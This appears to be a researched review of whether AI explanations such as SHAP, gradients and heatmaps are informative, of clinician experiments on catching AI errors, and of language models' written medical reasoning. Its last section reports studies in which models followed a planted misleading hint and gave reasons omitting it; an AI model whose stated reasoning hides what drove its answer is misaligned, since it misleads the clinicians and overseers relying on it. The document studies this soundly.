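$$\left|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$$

For the temperature model, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would put the score at 39°C between 0.475 and 0.525. A $\beta$ of 2 would allow any score from −0.5 to 1.5, which includes every possible probability. Limiting the size of the gradient is not enough by itself, because a small gradient can still change direction abruptly.

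A developer who can't show that the whole model is this smooth can instead check inputs close to the patient's and report the gradient along with how much it varies within a stated distance. The explanation is then informative, as long as the model's gradients are also limited in size.

### SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors

Similar results hold for other kinds of explanation. Several concern decision trees, models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions needed to sort any one case.

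| Explanation | What the user receives | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a tiny change in each feature | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A share of the output for each feature | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual | A changed case with a different result | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or no smaller change would alter the result |
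| Anchor | A rule that usually guarantees the same result | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs across the whole population. The result holds because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put each random case in a box too small to contain any case that shares a feature value with the patient, and can then fit any labels without changing the SHAP values.

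Counterfactuals and anchors can be informative even for very complex models, because their strongest forms describe a whole region of cases. If no change smaller than a given size would alter the result, the user knows the result for every case within that distance. Ordinary counterfactual software doesn't guarantee this, because it stops once it finds some nearby case with a different result.

This weakens the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A lender could truthfully tell a customer that €10,000 more in savings would have secured a loan. Without a guarantee about nearby values, the customer couldn't assume that €12,000 more would also have been enough.

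### A heart patient with a SHAP value of −0.22

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. They trained the model, a combination of 100 small decision trees, on a public dataset of patients. One patient is 43 years old, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. SHAP divides the model's output as follows:

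$$f(x_0) = \Phi_1(x_0) + \dots + \Phi_d(x_0) + \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j(x_0)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the average output across patients. The output is a raw score, with positive scores meaning heart disease, so −0.22 does not mean that the patient's age lowers the risk by 22 percentage points.

The doctor can't tell from one value whether similar patients get similar values. In this model most patients of about 43 do, with values between roughly −0.3 and −0.1. But when the researchers trained a random forest, another combination of trees, on the same data, one patient's nearest neighbours had both positive and negative values for age, even when they were almost the same age.

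The doctor also can't conclude that the patient's score would be higher at an older age just because 53-year-olds have SHAP values for age of about zero. The value for age is only one term in the sum, and growing older can change the others too.

For example, a small invented model uses only age, which is 43 or 53, and whether exercise brings on angina (chest pain). All four combinations are equally common, and the model's average score is 0.23.

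| Score | Aged 43 | Aged 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No angina | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Angina | 0.50 | 0.42 |

For a 43-year-old with angina, SHAP considers both orders in which the two facts could become known. If age comes first, the expected score falls by 0.48, from 0.23 to −0.25, the average for 43-year-olds. If angina comes first, the expected score is 0.46, and learning the age raises it by 0.04 to 0.50. The average of the two changes due to age is −0.22, the same value as in the researchers' example.

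| | At 43 | At 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SHAP value for age | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| SHAP value for angina | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| Patient's score | 0.50 | 0.42 |

If this patient were 53, the SHAP value for age would be 0.44 higher, but the score would be 0.08 lower because the value for angina would fall by 0.52. Every number in the explanation is correct, but a doctor who read it in the natural way would get the direction of the change in the score wrong.

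Günther and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained model. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, SHAP values for age rose with age, but raising only that patient's age lowered the score. For a different group of patients, the model's SHAP values gave roughly the right impression. A doctor who saw only one patient's values couldn't tell whether they were misleading.

The natural reading is safe if the model is additive, meaning its score is a sum of contributions that each depend on one feature. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature. Few complex models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive for a limited group of patients. The researchers suggest that providers check this and report it with the explanation.

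Such a check can satisfy the definition and still be of little use. Suppose a model outputs a probability, and the developer guarantees that each SHAP value varies by no more than a stated amount among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is informative if those amounts add up to less than the patient's predicted probability. For a patient with a predicted risk of 87%, they could add up to 86 percentage points, which would allow similar patients to have any predicted risk from 1% to 100%.

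### Can SHAP answer a specific question?

Informativeness is abstract, and a doctor usually has a narrower question, such as whether higher blood pressure would raise this patient's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied such questions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input.

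They treat the user's conclusion like a medical test. Its sensitivity is the chance of recognising a given behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the chance of recognising its absence, both for the least favourable model. For any user who relies only on the attribution scores, they prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin does just as well, with 50% for each. The theorem applies when the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including those that ordinary neural networks can represent. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on a typical model. But even for a very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

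They also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests are weaker evidence about medical heatmaps because they left out Grad-CAM and examined single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, while a radiologist is more interested in a whole patch.

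Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP-style values and LIME can't reliably identify the features that matter for a particular prediction, even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact.

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, choosing the question first and then running the model many times does work. In their example, a developer wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they swapped side markers between X-rays.

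### When two methods disagree

One explanation may prove little, and developers who compare several to gain confidence may find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

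The interviewees cared most about which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. To measure the first of these, the researchers calculated the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

If two explanation methods each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. Krishna and colleagues report that leading methods often disagreed, across several kinds of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so medical device companies may have better procedures.

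Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simpler function to the model near the case in question. They define "near" and measure error differently, so two of them can correctly answer different questions. The radiologist can't tell which question a heatmap answers if the manual describes it only as showing "what influenced the result".

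Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users from conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Changing the explanation without changing the predictions

A provider who wants a model to look harmless can exploit the same gaps. To calculate SHAP values, the software usually combines one patient's features with those of others, which can produce impossible patients, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kg. Günther and colleagues show that changing a model's outputs for such cases can change the SHAP values of real patients without changing any real patient's prediction. *SHLIME* (2025) reports that developers can build models that manipulate both LIME and SHAP explanations, and proposes combining the two methods as a defence.

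In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on post-hoc explanations when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests. A hospital supplier that chooses the explanation method, its settings and how it is tested has some of the same freedom as such a provider, even though hospitals and their suppliers are not usually opponents.

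Explanations can shift without any intent to deceive, for example when developers sort numbers such as age into bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) reports that using three bands typically moved about 5% of the total SHAP credit, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, although some predictions hardly changed. The features at the top stayed in place, so a doctor who looked only at the top three would not have noticed the change.

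An outside auditor could look for manipulation by collecting many predictions with their explanations and checking whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs. A notified body with access to the model could avoid part of this difficulty by testing the model directly.

### How much do the proofs say about real networks?

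Günther and colleagues conclude from their theorems that it is hard to imagine current explanation methods being suitable for high-risk AI, including under the AI Act, unless the developer confirms that the model is simple or that its explanations are locally stable.

The main objection is that the theorems allow for any function in a huge class, including ones that no training process would produce. Trained networks may be much better behaved, and Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate while their gradients change slowly. Their mathematics applies to images in principle, but they didn't study medical images, and their proofs don't cover Grad-CAM. They also test only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much.

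This probably explains why heatmaps have exposed real shortcuts even though the theorems offer no guarantee. Developers who saw highlighted side markers could reasonably assume that the network would treat similar X-rays alike, but the heatmap alone could not have justified that assumption.

Explaining one decision can involve claims about other cases, so it also doesn't help to object that an explanation is only meant to account for that one decision. If a radiologist reads a red patch as the reason for the 87%, that reading implies that the score would have been lower without the cloudiness there. This is a claim about a different image, and the theorems leave claims of that kind unsupported.

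The manufacturer can find out how its own model behaves, so it bears the burden of showing that the model is smooth around typical X-rays. If it does, the worst-case theorem no longer applies there. Without that evidence, a hospital has no mathematical reason to trust the explanation beyond the case on the screen.

### Could looking inside the network do better?

The theorems concern short summaries of a model's behaviour, such as one number per feature. The full list of parameters leaves only one possible function, so by the definition above nothing could be more informative. But nobody can read seven million numbers as an explanation.

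Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to bridge this gap by working out what a network's internal parts do. In the pneumonia classifier, they might find that one of the 1,024 feature maps in the last layer responds to side markers. They could then switch that map off and measure how the score changes across thousands of X-rays. The result would describe the network's behaviour over many cases, which a single gradient or SHAP value doesn't.

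An internal explanation can still mislead if nobody tests it. Researchers might label a feature map "cloudy lung" because cloudy lungs activate it most strongly, and miss that it also responds to traces of a particular scanner. To support the label, they would need to show that the map responds to cloudiness on X-rays from other scanners, and that changing the map's activation alters the pneumonia score as expected if the label is correct.

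## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often trust AI more when it comes with an explanation, but experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help them notice its mistakes. In a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, heatmaps did little to offset the harm from a biased model, even though the heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis. Some small studies had better results with other formats, such as showing similar past cases.

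### What a fair experiment compares

To measure how useful an explanation is, researchers have to compare clinicians who see it with clinicians who see only the AI's output, and score their accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. An explanation that only makes clinicians agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong.

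Some favourable results come from studies that tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example, and its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, describe an experiment in which 223 physicians read X-rays with and without annotations that served as explanations. The annotations made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy, but they improved that of emergency and internal medicine doctors when the advice was correct.

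### How strongly wrong advice influences clinicians

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions that come without explanations. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

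| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. But Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists' performance without AI. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade, which would explain part of the gap. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not proof.

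A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), made the missing comparison by having nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The scans were the same, so case difficulty can't explain the change, but 30 readings per group is a small sample.

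The AI can also mislead clinicians by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. A heatmap can't correct this kind of error if the software shows heatmaps only when it finds something.

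Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed several remedies, including teaching users about the system's reasoning. Explanations are supposed to do something similar for each case.

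### Heatmaps that pointed to the bias

A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether explanations could offset a model's errors. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

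Each participant assessed two patients without AI, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see a heatmap with the AI's advice.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

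Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%. Accuracy here means correct diagnoses divided by total assessments, according to The Hospitalist. The table gives the change from the 73.0% baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, the heatmap group gained 1.5 points more, which is small compared with the uncertainty around each figure. With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, reduced accuracy slightly, or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost with the biased model. Even a 7.2-point recovery would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI.

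The heatmaps may have failed because they revealed the model's fault too indirectly. A clinician who saw a patch highlighted over an elderly patient's bones would have had to infer that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and then that age was distorting this prediction. Jabbour similarly argued that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Radiologists might do better because they look at X-rays all day, but few of the participants' usual tasks would have prepared them to diagnose a fault in a neural network.

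### Explanations drawn by radiologists

A second randomised experiment, also in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with help from a fictional AI tool called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared the tool's advice and drawn its explanations by hand, so the explanations were probably more sensible than those of many real systems.

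One group of physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw global explanations, which showed a typical image of the suggested diagnosis and stated that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

| ChestAId's advice | Physicians' accuracy with local explanations | Physicians' accuracy with global explanations |
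|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant when the AI's advice was correct but not when it was wrong, although the researchers cautioned that two wrong cases per physician might have been too few to detect a difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation.

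Combining the rows, which cover six cases where the AI was right and two where it was wrong, gives an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical images. A manufacturer that reported only these totals could say that boxes were five points better, although boxes gave no measurable help when the AI was wrong.

Physicians with boxes also decided faster whether to agree with the AI, both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. The researchers used this speed as a measure of "simple trust", which they described as reliance without verification. Quick agreement saves time when the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, it is the opposite of what Article 14 calls for.

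The experiment shows that most physicians can fail to notice that advice is wrong even when it comes with boxes drawn by expert radiologists. It can't show whether either explanation format was better than none, because no group saw ChestAId's advice without an explanation. It also can't show how a faithful explanation would perform, because there was no model for the boxes to describe.

### Tests with heatmaps and feature lists

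In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured how a heatmap affected participants' answers before they knew the AI's diagnosis. 40 radiographers and 54 student radiographers looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They gave an answer, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again. After looking at all the images from an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence and gave a final answer. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

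| AI's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, participants improved only after seeing its diagnosis. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw the heatmap and again after they saw the diagnosis, but the overall decline was not statistically significant. On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap significantly reduced average accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%. The heatmap may have drawn participants' attention away from the abnormality.

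The results come from an online survey that 43% of participants answered on a phone, so accuracy would probably be higher at a hospital workstation. Because participants saw the heatmap first, the experiment also doesn't measure what a heatmap adds for someone who already knows the diagnosis.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Twenty radiologists each assessed seven lung CT scans, first alone and then with AI that marked nodules and classified them as benign or malignant. Half of the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's features, including its size, solidity and margins. Expert radiologists had supplied these lists, but the participants believed the AI had produced them.

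Across 140 assessments, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported 27 times and their estimate of malignancy 32 times. Those who saw the feature lists did not make significantly more or fewer changes than those who didn't, but their trust in the system fell. Ewals and colleagues suggest that trust can suffer when the listed features don't consistently support the AI's estimate of malignancy. The radiologists may therefore have noticed inconsistencies, but with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on their decisions.

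A larger experiment, described by Ud Din and colleagues in their review of medical imaging studies, covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical features reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. Researchers had designed these explanations by hand too, so the result doesn't depend on the flaws of Grad-CAM or any other method.

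### What the 51 studies in the 2026 review measured

Ud Din and colleagues found many positive results, but most are about opinions. The table counts only studies that explicitly measured an outcome. "Safety" here means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept incorrect AI predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
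| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The encouraging figures for diagnostic decisions may not show that explanations help, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI at all. When the comparison was with no AI, a useful prediction could produce a positive result even if the heatmap added nothing.

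In one study listed as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the further increase with the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led neurosurgeons to change their decisions, 31% of the changes were wrong.

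In one of the two negative safety studies, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time, even when the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. Adding tumour location maps, and then more information about confidence, made the clinicians less accurate than with the simplest version of the AI. It also made the output harder to understand and had no significant effect on trust.

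Many of the studies are weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, and 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians. The review doesn't include the Michigan and ChestAId experiments, which were much larger than most of the studies it does include. Its totals are better evidence of what researchers choose to measure than of how well explanations work.

### Results from working hospitals

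Experiments with stored images leave out interruptions, time pressure and responsibility for a real patient. In 2020, researchers deployed an AI model with Grad-CAM heatmaps in an emergency department, where physicians were checking chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues report that the model was highly accurate, but the 45 physicians in the study did not change their diagnoses.

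This result may mean that the physicians were already making the right diagnoses, leaving little for the AI to improve, or that they ignored useful advice. Because they received the prediction and the heatmap together, the study can't show whether either alone would have had a different effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that clinicians will act on a heatmap just because it appears on the screen.

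Two studies from 2025 were more positive. Ud Din and colleagues report a significant improvement in diagnosis when clinicians at three centres used explainable AI to grade carotid artery narrowing from ultrasound videos in real time, but they don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI itself. In the other study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used AI that explained its assessment of fetal ultrasound scans through anatomical landmarks and image quality. They judged these explanations useful in about 75% of cases, which is a good sign for adoption but doesn't show whether the clinicians caught more errors.

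The largest trials of medical AI have not tested whether explanations help clinicians notice errors. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. This is strong evidence that AI can improve mammography screening, but it doesn't show what explanations add, because the trial compared AI with standard practice rather than with unexplained AI.

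### Explanations that may work better

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gave explanations a better chance of helping clinicians than most studies do. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and moles with the features they used for diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The researchers trained a model to detect these features and to diagnose melanoma when it found at least two signs of it. The model named the features and outlined where it found them, so clinicians didn't have to guess why an area mattered.

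In the reader study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases. Their accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

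Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to magnify skin lesions, tended to benefit slightly more, perhaps because they are better at checking whether a named feature is there. Accuracy fell in the group that rarely used dermoscopy. An explanation in medical vocabulary is easier to check than a red patch, but checking it still requires enough expertise.

Example-based explanations had some of the best results in Ud Din and colleagues' review. In the review's largest study, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another kind of heatmap, and reported greater understanding and trust. However, the participants were not medical experts, and these outcomes don't show whether doctors would catch errors. In another study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

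The study with similar cases was one of the two with positive safety results. Its researchers called the design "frictional AI" because it was meant to make readers think before settling on an answer. The other study, with ten participants, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, a format its researchers called "judicial". According to Ud Din and colleagues, the format improved accuracy and brought the clinicians' trust more in line with the AI's performance.

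These formats may help because they give the clinician something to compare. For the pneumonia software, a judicial display might show the cloudy area that suggests pneumonia alongside signs that point to heart failure. A radiologist would have to choose between two explanations for the cloudiness, whereas a single red patch mainly supports the software's answer.

Example images don't always prompt clinicians to question the AI, though. ChestAId's global explanations also used example images, but only of the diagnosis the AI had suggested, and they did not significantly improve physicians' performance when the advice was wrong. Showing an alternative diagnosis may matter more than the choice between examples and heatmaps. Larger experiments would need to confirm this, since the two positive safety studies had only 26 participants combined.

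Designers also have to get clinicians to read the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists who used AI advice on cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations because they seemed redundant, complicated or slow, and others looked for support for what they already believed. The researchers suggested requiring users to confirm a decision or consider an alternative. These steps would take time, which could be a serious problem for a radiologist with dozens of X-rays to report.

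### Why radiologists still value heatmaps

Radiologists who use these systems often describe heatmaps as helpful. In Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 11 radiologists in Thailand discussed software they had used for chest X-rays for about four years. One said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Several others named heatmaps among the most useful parts of the display.

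The radiologists said they examined the X-ray and formed a preliminary diagnosis, then looked at the AI's result and went back to the image to compare. If the AI highlighted something they hadn't noticed, they checked that spot. Used this way, a heatmap can draw attention to a missed abnormality even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its result.

The routine works less well when the radiologist and the AI agree. One radiologist said that if the AI flagged the same area that had already caused concern, "then we're done". The match may only show that both picked out the same cloudy area, even though it looks like a second opinion. If that area isn't pneumonia, the agreement makes the shared mistake harder to catch.

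Other evidence suggests that clinicians do judge AI by whether its heatmap matches their own view. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 12 radiographers qualified to report X-rays to assess heatmaps of the arm and hand. They disagreed with the heatmaps on abnormal examinations 45.8% of the time, and trusted the AI more when they agreed. Yet they agreed with the AI's final diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations, so they often accepted a diagnosis even when they found its heatmap implausible.

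Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray heatmaps were about as concentrated on the chest for the AI's false findings as for its correct ones. A radiologist can therefore come to trust the AI more because a heatmap matches their own view, even though the match doesn't give much information about whether the diagnosis is correct.

Clinicians' opinions are still useful evidence about how to design a display. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's participants wanted to switch heatmaps on and off, see which abnormality each patch referred to, and report recurring errors. They also learned from experience which errors their software tended to make, such as mistaking nipple shadows or heart-monitor leads for disease. That knowledge may help them catch errors more often than a heatmap does.

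Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six types of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Asking clinicians in a survey whether an explanation is clear or reassuring would not reveal either problem.

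### Do explanations give false reassurance?

An explanation gives false reassurance if it makes clinicians more confident in a wrong result, or more likely to accept it, than they would be with the result alone. The evidence that explanations increase confidence is stronger than the evidence that they lead clinicians to accept more errors.

Chanda and colleagues provide one of the clearest measurements because they showed clinicians the same model's diagnoses with and without explanations. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without an explanation and 67.9% of the time with one. The average increase was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.9, so the explanations may have made clinicians accept noticeably more errors, or they may have had no effect. Practice or fatigue could also have influenced the result, because the explanations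 always came last.

A larger study could settle the matter. If the true increase is 4.8 points and the results vary as much as they did here, researchers would need roughly 380 clinicians for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. They could instead use fewer clinicians and show each of them more cases that the model gets wrong.

Other studies also suggest that explanations can falsely reassure clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of six clinicians in which explanations increased confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which 41 practitioners making decisions about chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but were no better at identifying incorrect ones. The ChestAId experiment found that participants agreed faster when given boxes than when given example images, but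 it can't show whether either type of explanation increased agreement compared with no explanation.

In the Michigan experiment, by contrast, heatmaps reduced the estimated harm from the biased model by 2.3 points. That reduction may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the heatmaps made errors worse. Ewals and colleagues found that explanations reduced radiologists' trust, so explanations can also make people more cautious. The effect probably depends on whether the explanation looks convincing and whether the clinician can check it.

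Some reassurance comes from the AI's result itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their grade, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The researchers suggest this may reflect "passive reassurance". Without a comparison group that sees the AI's result but no explanation, researchers could easily attribute this effect to the heatmap.

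The red patch may make the radiologist more confident in the result, but the available studies give little reason to expect a matching increase in accuracy. None of the heatmap experiments described here showed a reliable improvement in catching the AI's errors. It is still uncertain whether a radiologist who sees the patch with the 87% accepts more wrong results than one who sees the 87% alone.

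## Are written reasons from language models more dependable?

Written reasons from a language model are easier to check than a heatmap, but tests have not shown that they are more faithful. Leading models can follow a misleading hint and then give medical reasons that do not mention the hint. In an experiment with 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasons improved accuracy, but radiologists who saw them accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain answer.

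### What written reasons add

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each new piece from everything before it. A vision-language model does the same but can also take images as input. Given the pneumonia X-ray and the patient's record, it might write that the patient has a temperature of 39°C and a raised white-cell count, that the lower right lung is cloudy, and that pneumonia is therefore likely. These claims are more specific than a red patch, and the radiologist can check the temperature and white-cell count against the record and look for the cloudiness on the X-ray.

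If a model gives its diagnosis before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out the steps first, and they become part of the text from which it computes its answer, so they aren't strictly a post-hoc explanation. But the X-ray and the record are also in the input, so the answer can depend on something that the written steps leave out.

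### Adding a hint that changes the answer

Researchers can't easily find out what determined a model's answer to an ordinary question, so they test its written reasons by adding something that changes the answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a common version of this test. Researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switched on 50 questions and acknowledged the hint's influence on 20 of them, it would score 40%.

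Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint named one option as correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others did.

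Models trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as reliable information from the user, so it isn't surprising that they complied. The researchers also searched for mentions of the hint with a pattern-matching program, which could have missed subtle ones. Newer models have since replaced all three. The missing mentions are still a concern for hospitals, where the hint could be a referring doctor's note suggesting pneumonia. If the model took its diagnosis from the note but listed only findings from the X-ray, the radiologist would mistake the referring doctor's opinion for an independent second one.

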